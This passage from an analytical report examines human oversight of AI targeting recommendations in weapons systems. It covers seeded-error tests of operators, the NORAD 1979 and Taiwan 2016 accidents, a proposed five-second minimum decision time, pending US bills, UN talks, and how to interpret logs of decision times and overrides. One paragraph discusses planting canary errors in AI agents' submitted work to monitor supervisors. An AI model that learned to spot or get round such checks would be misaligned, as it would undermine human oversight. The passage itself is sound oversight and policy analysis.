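Operators may catch a seeded error because they recognise it as a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that 24% of a sample of projected images contained artefacts, such as visible traces of editing, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario. If operators always spot the artificial quarter of a set of tests and catch 80% of the rest, their score is 85%. Familiar images also inflate the score, so testers need a large library and have to keep replacing its images.

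Feedback can mislead operators too. Buser and colleagues note that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it has not added a threat. A weapons operator who objects to a proposal and then learns it isn't a test might likewise drop a sound objection. Withholding feedback until the engagement ends would avoid this.

Seeding also makes wrong proposals more common. If 20 of 1,000 real proposals are wrong, adding 30 seeded errors raises the share of wrong proposals from 2% to nearly 5%. People miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so operators may catch a larger share of wrong proposals than they would without seeding. Airports want this improvement because real bombs are so rare. A unit that seeds errors permanently keeps the improvement, but one that runs a two-week trial and then stops will probably overestimate how well its operators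 do afterwards.

A more serious weakness is that designers insert only the errors they can imagine. B., the Israeli officer who checked only whether a target was a man, would have caught every inserted error if all the false targets were women. If his account is right, he would still have missed most of the real errors. Testers can reduce the problem by copying mistakes the software has made on a test range or in past operations. But they can't copy a type of mistake that nobody has discovered, which is a reason to keep reviewing samples of real approvals too.

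Scores become less informative if operators have something to gain from them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting known errors, called canaries, in the work AI systems submit to human supervisors. They regard a missed canary as direct evidence of degraded judgement and suggest that it could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target. An operator with a bonus for catching planted errors could earn it by rejecting more of everything. Rejections of test items that contain no error would reveal this, but Buser and colleagues had no usable false-alarm data to check for it.

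### Test data that reached live systems

Testers can insert errors in a simulator or among real proposals at a working console. Operators may behave differently in a simulator because they know that nobody will die. Testing at a working console removes that assurance, but a mistake in the test could launch a real weapon. Two accidents illustrate the danger, although neither involved a test of whether operators catch errors.

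On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass missile attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US government auditor GAO, found that data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers by accident. Press reports at the time blamed a staff member for loading a training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and says that software simulating a Soviet attack was testing the computers when the simulation somehow passed into the regular warning display.

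How that happened remains unexplained. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that tests could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether human error, computer error or both had caused it.

NORAD staff couldn't immediately tell that the attack was false. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo, encloses an account that Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but within about a minute officers at several command posts noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. They concluded in under six minutes that the warning was false. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post still took off, though the president wasn't aboard.

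Independent sensors allowed the officers to find the error. A live test that falsified every feed on a console would remove that protection. It also could not measure scrutiny, because nothing on the screen would contradict the label.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that nobody could connect the test computer to the main system again without first warning everyone concerned. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate $16 million facility. The warning rule is hard to reconcile with a test that uses inserted errors, because an operator who expects an error will look harder for it. One compromise would be to warn everyone who could act on the operator's decision, but not the operator.

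NORAD had a related problem in June 1980. It checked its communication lines by sending other command posts messages in the format of a missile warning, normally with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty component replaced the zeros with other numbers, so the messages indicated a mass attack. NORAD then switched to an ordinary communications format for these checks. A seeded error has to look real to the operator, but the message that carries it could similarly use a format that no launcher accepts.

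The second accident happened on 1 July 2016, while the crew of a Taiwanese corvette at a naval base in Kaohsiung were preparing for an exercise that would only simulate a missile launch. According to Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016), the defence ministry's investigation found that the petty officer in charge had his subordinates connect all four of the ship's anti-ship missiles, although only two simulation devices were available to prevent a launch. He set two missiles to combat mode and left a junior petty officer alone in the operations room to enter target coordinates. The junior officer continued through the launch procedure and ordered both missiles to fire. A simulation device stopped one, but the other flew about 40 nautical miles and hit a fishing boat, killing the captain and injuring three crew members.

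On the day of the accident, an unnamed ministry source told Defense News (2016) that an enlisted man had switched the system from simulation to combat mode, but the later investigation attributed that setting to his supervisor. A navy official quoted in Taipei Times (2016) said the supervisor had misunderstood ambiguous orders and thought the exercise required all four missiles. The official also said the junior officer had pressed the launch button by accident while rehearsing.

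### Keeping a test away from the weapon

On the corvette, the mode setting, the orders and the supervision all failed, and only the simulation device stopped a missile from launching. A live test with inserted errors would need a physical barrier of that kind on every weapon the console controls, and a second person would have to check the barriers before the test began. The false target proposal would have to stay on one console, because if it appeared on a neighbouring unit's map, people there could react to a vehicle that doesn't exist.

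However, a unit with physically blocked weapons can't defend itself if a real missile arrives during the test. When a crew has a minute or less to respond, as the Patriot crew did in March 2003, removing the barriers could take too long. This probably rules out inserting errors during live air defence operations. Hunter and colleagues similarly say that drills for military operators who use AI to detect threats must take place in a dedicated training environment. They suggest long sessions to imitate the sustained attention the job requires.

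Live tests would be easier to control with target lists, because days may pass between an analyst's approval and a strike. A tester could insert a fictional building and remove it as soon as the analyst had decided. The main danger is that somebody copies the entry to another list before it is removed, so the tester would have to trace every copy. The coordinates stored with the entry could also point to an empty training range, even if the map showed the analyst a different location. Real proposals would still need a full review during the test, because an analyst who suspects that a strange entry is fictional may not report what is wrong with it.

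### From the simulator to operations

No armed force seems to have published results from seeded tests of target recommendations. Hunter and colleagues had not tried out the military drill they proposed. They also outline a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer exam questions without AI, with AI, or with AI that makes one or two deliberate errors, followed by feedback. The trial would show whether a drill makes people rely less on bad advice in an exam, but they acknowledge that the result might not hold in other settings.

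The airport results suggest that seeded tests are better at identifying the stronger operators than at predicting how many real errors they will catch. Even the ability to identify stronger operators may not carry over to a weapons simulator, because the screeners took both kinds of test at work, on the same machines and among real bags. Simulator scores could be too high if operators expect errors and look for them, or too low if they don't take the exercise seriously. Comparisons within the simulator are more reliable. If operators catch 60 of 80 seeded errors with one screen layout and 72 of the same 80 with another, the second layout is probably better in service too, even if both detection rates are lower in service than in the simulator.

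An army could check its simulator with real objects, as the airport checked its projected images. During a field exercise with unloaded weapons, it could drive a fire engine past the sensors, choosing one that its software often mistakes for a launcher. The operators would see live images and a wrong label from the software itself. If those who did well in the simulator also caught more of these errors, the army would have some evidence that simulator scores predict performance at the console, though not that they predict it under fire.

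## Proposals for a minimum decision time

Testers can use seeded errors to find out how well operators check proposals, but an operator with one second to respond has no time to check anything. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement.

### The five-second floor

The proposal has two exceptions. A commander could waive the five-second minimum when the mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The group compares this with existing notification rules for cyber operations and covert action. Time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. A companion article, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, lists systems that shoot down rockets and mortar shells, as well as systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist,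 which protect vehicles by destroying incoming grenades and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds. The minimum would apply by default to attacks on people or platforms when time isn't critical.

The proposal doesn't specify how long a waiver would last. If one waiver could cover a whole campaign, commanders could avoid the rule for months by notifying Congress once. A waiver for each engagement would be harder to abuse, but a commander who needs to act five seconds sooner has no time to complete the paperwork.

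Many engagements already take longer than the proposed minimum. In the road-monitoring example, the weapon leaves the launcher 19 seconds after the software recommends the attack, so the operator would notice no difference. The 20-second reviews reported from Gaza and a strike on a target that an analyst approved the day before would also satisfy the rule. The rule would slow down somebody who approves proposals in a second or two. Even at five seconds each, though, one person could approve 5,000 proposals, Maven's reported daily capacity with language models, in just under seven hours.

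That calculation assumes that each proposal gets its own five seconds. If 50 proposals appear together and their clocks run at once, an operator can wait five seconds and approve the whole batch, which averages a tenth of a second each. A queue can cause the same problem, because the five seconds for the last proposal may run out before the operator has opened it. A law could prevent this by requiring that the clock start when the operator opens a proposal and that only one clock run at a time. The 50 proposals would then take at least 250 seconds.

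### Approval or a chance to veto

It is unclear whether the proposal would require a human to approve each attack or only give someone time to stop it. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the minimum time would make semi-autonomous operation the default, and describes a semi-autonomous system as one that stops and waits for human approval. But it also says operators need the time to "intervene if the machine output is wrong", which they could also do with only a veto. The companion article's only requirement is that five seconds pass between the recommendation and the engagement, so quite different consoles would meet it.

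| Console | The operator does nothing | The operator presses "approve" after 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown with a veto | The weapon fires after 5 seconds | Not applicable, since no approval is needed |
| Approval with delayed release | No attack | The weapon fires after 5 seconds unless the operator cancels |
| Approval with a locked button | No attack | Nothing happens until the operator presses again after 5 seconds |

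The difference matters most when a weapon loses contact with its operator. On a veto console, the countdown would run out and the weapon would fire. This would satisfy the five-second minimum, although nobody could have stopped the attack. On either approval console, the weapon would not fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, but also one of the situations in which errors are most dangerous, because no human can call the weapon back. A law that allowed a veto countdown would also have to require a working link to offer any protection in those cases.

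With delayed release, an operator who approves after one second has four more seconds to notice the ladder on the fire engine and cancel. The locked button prevents early approval but gives the operator no reason to look at the picture while waiting. Nobody seems to have compared the two designs for weapons.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced several bills on human control of weapons in the summer of 2026, but none appears to have adopted the five-second minimum. The House's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use an autonomous or AI-enabled system for an intentionally lethal purpose. Oversight with a chance to veto might be enough, because the bill lists these as alternatives.

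According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the House bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. This could improve scrutiny more than a few extra seconds would, because it would give the operator evidence that might contradict the software. However, that source can still contain the same mistake as the software, for example if both rely on the same outdated map.

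A Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would require weapon systems to record target selection data, decision logic and operator actions in enough detail for a review after the engagement. These records would help investigators find out what was on the screen when the operator approved the engagement. The bill would also let commanders or operators intervene to end the use of force, but only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer might argue that its design leaves no time for them to intervene.

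The time limits in Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, restrict how long a weapon may operate. The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* says the act would confine an autonomous weapon to a defined area, set of targets and timeframe. If the weapon could not complete the engagement within those limits, it would have to break off until an operator and a commander had reviewed the case. A law could include both this kind of limit, which stops a weapon from acting on an old decision, and the five-second floor, which is meant to stop people from deciding too quickly.

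The Senate's draft defence authorization bill would essentially ban lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Directive 3000.09 uses nearly the same phrase but doesn't define it. The draft would also create a repository of system failures and near misses, Arms Control Today reports. If the repository included wrong proposals that operators stopped, it would give investigators some of the data they need to estimate a detection rate.

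### How long drivers need

Americans for Responsible Innovation says that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimally effective awareness of a situation, and that extra time brings little benefit after about seven. Five seconds is the midpoint of that range. The group's main evidence is about drivers taking back control from automated cars. The companion article calls this a close civilian analogue, chosen because research on weapons is scarce.

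Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated videos of traffic on a three-lane road. The videos lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, so the experiment did not test five seconds. After each video, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster or about the same speed.

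| What participants had to reproduce | When longer videos stopped helping significantly |
|---|---|
| Which lane the cars were in | After 3 seconds |
| How many cars there were | After 7 seconds |
| Where exactly the cars were | After 12 seconds |
| How fast the cars were moving | No limit found up to 20 seconds |

The seven-second figure therefore applies to counting cars, not to judging their speeds, which people could do well only after finding the cars and watching them for a while. The three-second figure is harder to trace, but it may come from an earlier pilot study in which seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over the car. The shortest time was three seconds, but participants generally considered 12 seconds sufficient.

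Lu and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend a single lead time for all traffic situations, because the time people need depends so much on how complex the situation is. They also think their results may underestimate that time. Their participants were alert and knew what they would have to do, whereas a real driver might be drowsy or reading. The task also mostly tested perception, since participants did not have to work out which cars mattered or decide what to do about them.

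Some of the other driving studies they cite support a figure of around five seconds. In one by Mok and colleagues, few drivers with two seconds' warning got past a hazard safely, while those with five or eight seconds drove considerably more safely. But *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, an experiment that compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds, points to a longer time. Lu and colleagues report that its drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they were driving themselves.

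This research suggests that a person who has just turned to a complex scene will miss things in the first few seconds. An operator who has just turned to a screen showing four or five vehicles would probably have similar difficulty. But an operator who has already watched a vehicle for six minutes is more like a driver who never gave up control, and may need no more time. The finding on speed matters when the operator has to judge whether a bus will reach the launcher before the missile does. Five seconds may be too short for that.

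Lu and colleagues also mention a 1988 study by Oestmann and colleagues that is closer to the task of checking a still image. Radiologists had either a quarter of a second or unlimited time to look for cancer in an X-ray. In a quarter of a second they detected 70% of obvious cancers and 30% of subtle ones. With unlimited time they detected 98% and 74%. Extra time helped more with the subtle cases, so the right minimum for a weapons operator probably depends on how easy the software's mistakes are to see. The results for these two viewing times don't show how much of the improvement comes within the first five seconds.

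Asking operators how long they need may be a poor way to set a minimum decision time. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they had too little time did not necessarily do worse than the others.

### Ten-second-old positions

In Bryant and Smith's simulated infantry engagements, participants could look at a handheld map that showed where friendly soldiers were, and in some rounds the positions on the map were ten seconds old. The companion article takes its upper limit from this experiment. It says that a ten-second delay made soldiers worse at identifying targets, and concludes that waiting longer than that can have real drawbacks. But the delay was in the map data and had nothing to do with how long participants waited or thought.

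When the map showed old positions, the 24 participants shot at friendly soldiers significantly more often, and warning them about the delay did not help. They still hit more than 90% of the enemies. Their sensitivity did not change significantly, but their criterion moved towards shooting. They probably took a missing blue dot on the map to mean that the person in front of them was an enemy, when the map had not yet updated.

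Bryant and Smith call their choice of a ten-second delay somewhat arbitrary. They tested no other delay, so the experiment could not have found a limit even on how outdated positions can be. They also left response times out of their analysis because they could not separate the time participants took to notice a figure from the time they took to identify it. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how long an operator should have to decide.

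If the console freezes the picture when the proposal appears, a minimum decision time could leave the operator acting on older information. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 metres in five seconds. A rule that required a wait would also need to require live images wherever the sensors can supply them.

### Too short at ten seconds, sufficient at five

Americans for Responsible Innovation says that less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact when a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado. It argues that nobody can understand and override a recommendation in so short an engagement. Critics can reasonably ask why a five-second minimum would then be enough.

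The group replies that time is necessary but not sufficient. Operators also need training, a display that shows the basis for the recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. In its view, none of these can help an operator who has no time to use them. The companion article concedes that the Tornado case doesn't prove that five seconds would have prevented the shootdown.

That reply answers part of the objection, and the two periods also start and end at different points. Ten seconds from detection to impact includes the time the software takes to form a proposal and the missile's flight time, and might leave the operator only two or three seconds. A five-second minimum between proposal and launch would give the operator more time. But if an operator cannot judge a recommendation in ten seconds, the claim that extra time brings little benefit after seven seconds must be wrong,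 at least for air defence.

The case is also a weak example because the facts are disputed. If the crew had about a minute to decide, as the British board of inquiry found, the minimum decision time would have made no difference.

The minimum might not have applied in any case, because the proposal exempts systems that intercept incoming munitions and the software had labelled the Tornado a missile. If the exemption depends on how the software classifies the target, a misidentified aircraft loses the protection because of the mistake the operator is supposed to catch. Exempting particular weapons instead would avoid this problem for Trophy, which only engages projectiles, but a Patriot battery can engage both aircraft and missiles. Congress would have to choose between delaying Patriot's defence against real missiles and allowing it to fire without delay at anything it labels a missile.

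### Experiments with enforced waiting

The more important question is whether people who have to wait catch more mistakes. The experiments on this used civilian tasks. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Joon Sung Park and colleagues, 2019) reports that people were better at judging an algorithm's accuracy when they had to wait for its answer.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose ingredient substitutions that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some got an AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, record their own answer first, or ask to see it. Taken together, these three designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. People gave the worst ratings to the designs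 that reduced over-reliance the most. Because the main result combines the three designs, it doesn't establish how much waiting would achieve by itself.

In both experiments the wait came before the advice, so people could use it to form their own view. Under the five-second rule, the operator would already have seen the label "launcher" and might spend the time looking for features that confirm it. A console could instead show the picture for five seconds before revealing the label, which would be closer to the experiments. That might not help either, since recording a prediction first made no clear difference to accuracy in Fogliato and colleagues' re-arrest experiment.

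Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to the proposed rule in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They varied how long people had to consider an AI's prediction about a student's performance, and found that more time helped people move away from the AI's answer. In a second experiment, they gave people more time when the AI had low confidence. Combined with an explanation, the extra time improved the joint performance of the person and the AI when the AI was unsure and wrong. It doesn't follow that more time helps when the AI is confident and wrong, which is the more dangerous case for a weapons operator.

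Time pressure can also change which kinds of AI assistance help. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues had people solve logic puzzles with several forms of AI assistance. Some forms were more useful under time pressure than without it, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the assistance differently from those who did not. A delay that works well for analysts who are not rushed might therefore fail for operators at an air-defence console.

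These results suggest that waiting can help people detect wrong advice when they have something to examine and are willing to examine it. None of the experiments tested a five-second delay on a decision to attack. An army could test this in a simulator by showing operators a mix of sound proposals and proposals with seeded errors, using the same kinds of error with no delay, a five-second delay and a 20-second delay. The test would again need about 160 errors for each delay to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 90%.

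An enforced delay would also remove some of the evidence that decision times now provide. Suppose operators approve 300 of 1,000 proposals in under two seconds, too quickly to have checked them. If the console locked the approve button for five seconds, the same operators might approve all 300 at 5.1 seconds, and the log would look better even though they had checked nothing more. The console could preserve the evidence by recording button presses during the locked period. Operators who learned about this would probably stop pressing early, so eye tracking or a record of which feeds they opened would be more reliable.

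### Timeliness without a number

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have mostly described the kind of control they want instead of proposing a number of seconds. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's levels of control, which draw on the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey, range from a person who deliberates about a target before starting an attack to a machine that attacks without human involvement. At the level just below full autonomy, the machine selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. Sharkey considers this unacceptable because a short veto period reinforces automation bias and leaves no time for deliberation or doubt. On that view, a law setting a five-second veto period would permit an arrangement that ought to be illegal. A five-second minimum would be less objectionable if the attack could not proceed without a person's approval.

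Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for scrutiny of weapons, wrote *Key elements of meaningful human control* for a UN meeting in 2016. The paper says that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in any substantive sense. It calls for timely human judgement and action, and for the potential to intervene in time. It sets no minimum decision time, and its argument doesn't depend on one. Under the laws of war, people must judge each attack in the circumstances of the moment, and what they know about those circumstances goes out of date.

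A decision can be made too early as well as too quickly. In a 2025 statement to UN talks, Human Rights Watch said that people should exercise control at the time of an attack, not long before, because they have to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage under current conditions. It also said that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it. If a weapon strikes two seconds after selecting a target, a switch that takes three seconds to work cannot stop it.

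An approval that an analyst gives days before a strike satisfies any minimum decision time anyone is likely to propose, even if circumstances have changed since. An expiry time would deal with this better than a minimum. The approval could lapse after, say, six hours unless someone looked at a current picture.

Positions that don't specify a number of seconds avoid having to choose one figure for every weapon, but they are harder to enforce. An inspector can search a log for every engagement that took less than five seconds. But to decide whether a judgement was "timely", the inspector would have to know what the operator could see and how quickly the situation was changing, and two inspectors might disagree. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that the undefined standard in Directive 3000.09 lets an operator comply after merely scanning a recommendation.

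### What a delay costs

The companion article acknowledges that a delay could give China or Russia an advantage if their weapons attack at machine speed. It responds that American systems already operate with other delays, such as slow data links, and that even fast systems like Aegis leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene. These examples show that a short delay need not make a system useless, but adding another five seconds could still do harm, especially if existing delays already use up most of the time available.

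Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on how many mistakes it prevents and how many sound targets escape because of it. If operators attack every target that doesn't escape and that they don't override, and the delay leaves false overrides unchanged, it does more good than harm when

e × g × W > (1 − e) × m × L

Here e is the system error rate, g is the increase in the detection rate, and m is the share of sound targets that escape because of the delay. W is the harm from attacking a wrong target, and L is the harm from letting a sound one go.

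Suppose 2% of 1,000 proposals are wrong and the delay raises the detection rate by 20 percentage points. Operators then stop four more wrong attacks. If 1% of the 980 sound targets escape during the delay, the army loses the chance to hit about ten launchers. The delay is then worthwhile if one wrong attack is worse than letting about two and a half launchers escape. If only 0.1% escape, the army misses about one launcher, and the case for the delay is much stronger. If operators spend the five seconds waiting for the button to unlock, detection does not improve, and the delay lets targets escape without stopping any more wrong attacks. Nobody appears to have measured the gain in detection or the share of targets that escape for a real weapon system.

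A minimum decision time does the most harm when many threats arrive at once. If 40 attack drones are a minute away and one operator must spend five seconds on each in turn, the operator can approve engagements against only 12 before the rest arrive. If the five-second periods run simultaneously, the operator can approve all 40 after five seconds, but has no time to check them individually. The proposed exemption for incoming munitions would probably cover these drones. It is less clear whether it would cover a drone that could be carrying either a camera or a bomb, because the proposal covers platforms but exempts munitions.

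### One floor or a scale

A five-second minimum would be pointless for some decisions and far too short for others. In the road-monitoring system, opening and examining the second sensor feed takes at least five seconds, so the minimum would leave time for only one such check. An operator with three feeds would need longer, while one who has already seen the launcher raise its rail might need no more time.

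Americans for Responsible Innovation describes its five-second figure as a minimum. Commanders could require more time where many civilians live nearby, where the type of target is ambiguous, or where mistakes are hard to reverse. But commanders can already do this without a law. The risk is that officials come to treat five seconds as the proper length of a review and cite full compliance as proof of careful judgement.

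An alternative is to vary the minimum with the strength of the evidence, as Rastogi and colleagues did. In a hypothetical example, 900 of 1,000 proposals have high confidence scores and 100 have low ones. Twenty proposals are wrong, 14 of them with low scores. A proper check takes 20 seconds, and operators wait only as long as the console requires.

| | Five seconds for every proposal | Two seconds for high scores, 32 for low |
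|---|---|---|
| Total minimum time | 5,000 seconds | 5,000 seconds |
| Proposals with time for a proper check | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals with time for a proper check | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

For the same total time, the variable minimum gives operators time to check most of the wrong proposals properly. However, it depends on the software giving low confidence scores to proposals that are likely to be wrong, and those scores may become unreliable when conditions change. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that Maven's image recognition, trained on pictures from the Middle East and Afghanistan, was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine until its developers added local images. In such conditions, software can give high scores to wrong proposals. If only 4 of the 20 wrong proposals had low scores, the variable minimum would give operators time to check those 4 properly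 but would speed up approval of the other 16.

Setting a longer minimum when a mistake could do more harm avoids this dependence on the software's confidence. A console could require more time whenever a map shows houses within 200 metres of the target, however the software classifies the target. The map might be out of date, and an enemy who learned the rule could park launchers near houses to gain time. But a person can check the target's location independently, and the location is related to the harm a mistake would do.

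A law could combine these approaches by requiring each armed force to set a minimum for each type of system, based on tests of how long operators take to catch seeded errors. The force would also have to publish the tests or submit them to inspectors. This would take more work than setting a fixed minimum in law, such as five seconds, and a force that disliked delays could make its tests easy. Until the tests were done, a fixed minimum would prevent the fastest approvals, if the law required operators to approve an engagement and didn't just give them a chance to veto it.

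### The UN talks

Negotiators have discussed human control of weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. A group of government experts meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. In 2025 its chair circulated a paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch read the paper as treating kill switches as a direct form of control and preset limits as an indirect one, and complained that the distinction was unclear.

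It is unclear whether the group's draft elements of September 2026 contain any minimum decision time. A single minimum time for all weapons would be hard to combine with a standard that varies with the context. A duty to give operators enough time for the particular system and target would fit such a standard more easily, and states would interpret that duty for themselves.

On 21 November 2026, after a five-day review conference in Geneva, the convention's member states agreed that the expert group should spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Anews, a Turkish news outlet, the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said one was still possible.

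The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately, and pointed out that 163 states had called for such negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. If states decide to require a minimum decision time, it would fit most naturally among those restrictions. Negotiators would have to decide whether operators get that time to approve an attack or only to stop one.

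## Reading decision times and overrides together

An investigator has to look at how decision times and overrides vary from case to case to find out whether operators spent longer on the proposals that needed it. Checking that every decision in the log met a minimum time is not enough to establish this.

Two new hypothetical operators, A and B, each handle 1,000 proposals on the road-monitoring system. Each overrides 20 and takes a median of 12 seconds per proposal. Without seeing the software's label or the operator's decision, reviewers rate 100 of each operator's proposals as doubtful, for instance because a tree hides half the vehicle.

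| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Median time, all 1,000 proposals | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Median time, 100 doubtful proposals | 40 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Median time, 900 other proposals | 11 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Override rate, all 1,000 proposals | 2% | 2% |
| Overrides of doubtful proposals | 16 (16%) | 2 (2%) |
| Overrides of other proposals | 4 (0.4%) | 18 (2%) |

If A's overrides had been random, about 2 of the 20 would have been of doubtful proposals. Sixteen were, which is far too many for chance, so A was responding to something that set the doubtful proposals apart. This is some evidence of appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as telling correct from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

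B's overrides were distributed as chance would predict. That fits an operator who approves out of habit and stops one attack in fifty because of fog. But 2 overrides in 100 are also compatible with a true override rate of up to about 7%, so B may have responded weakly to the doubtful proposals without it showing in the log.

A doubtful proposal may still be sound. If only 2 of B's 100 doubtful proposals were wrong and B stopped those two, B handled the group perfectly. If only 2 of A's were wrong, A stopped at least 14 sound ones, and if 60 were wrong, A let at least 44 of them through. The pattern is evidence of scrutiny, but calculating the detection rate still requires finding out which proposals were wrong.

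### Time and difficulty

An investigator should first check whether an operator takes longer over harder decisions, because in approval mode nearly every decision has a recorded time, whereas A and B have only 20 overrides each. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) found that people making real decisions outside the laboratory took longer over difficult choices and decided faster under time pressure. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that review times are a sign of waning attention if they stay flat as the work gets more complex.

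Any extra key presses needed to reject a proposal rather than approve it can't explain A's median time on doubtful proposals. At least 50 of the 100 doubtful proposals took A 40 seconds or longer, and at most 16 of those were overrides, so A spent that long on at least 34 proposals before approving them.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied a similar relationship between time and error detection in programming. They had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote short pieces of code. In some tasks the code contained an error that the supplied checks didn't catch. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the error and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they looked before noticing the problem. A weapons log avoids this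 problem if it measures time only up to the decision.

Decision times can also shrink with experience. In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) analysed 66,049 alerts that asked doctors at a Singapore hospital whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. Doctors spent an average of 5.9 seconds on their first alert and 2.4 seconds on their sixtieth. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds. But a dismissed alert came back whenever the doctor reopened the patient's record, and a doctor who had already decided to keep the catheter in had little reason to reread the alert.

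An operator who gets faster at deciding on easy proposals may be growing more skilled. It is more worrying if the operator used to spend 40 seconds on doubtful proposals and now spends 12 on every proposal.

### Where the overrides fall

The next check is whether overrides fall mainly on doubtful proposals. Operators A and B overrode the same number of proposals but in different cases, and this difference corresponds to the discrimination loss that Guo and colleagues measure.

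Operators can override wrong recommendations more often than correct ones and still accept most of the wrong ones. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment in which an aid recommended a manoeuvre to the left or right. Participants followed 75.3% of its correct recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones. The paper takes this as a sign that they weren't following blindly, but the two rates imply a d′ of only about 0.5, less than half that of the weak Unit B in the earlier example.

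Later findings can help show whether people departed from a recommendation in the right cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined what happened to families whom child-welfare staff investigated despite a middling risk score. The county later provided services to more than half of the families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others with similar displayed scores. The county could learn this only about families it investigated. An army similarly can't check whether an operator was right to reject a recommendation if the vehicle drives away.

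### Busy hours and late shifts

An operator may show A's pattern on a quiet morning and B's during an attack. Suppose 30 of A's 100 doubtful proposals arrived in busy hours, and A overrode 2 of those (7%) and 14 of the other 70 (20%). Even if A's judgement had been the same throughout, chance would put 2 or fewer of the 16 overrides in the busy hours about one time in twelve. A drop in A's median decision time on doubtful proposals, from 45 seconds to 14 in busy hours, would be better evidence of a change because chance would be a much less likely explanation.

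An investigator should compare the rush with quiet periods both before and after it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* reports that people who had worked under time pressure behaved much the same once the experimenters removed it. An investigator who compared a busy hour only with the hour after it might therefore find no difference and wrongly conclude that the rush had no effect.

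An operator can be busy because there are many proposals or because the proposals are hard. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied these separately for 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders about recommended care. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of acceptance, and clinicians who got more repeated reminders also accepted fewer. The researchers compared clinicians by their averages, so they couldn't tell whether the same person accepted fewer reminders on a harder day. To check for a similar effect in a weapons operator, an investigator needs to know the workload at the time of each decision.

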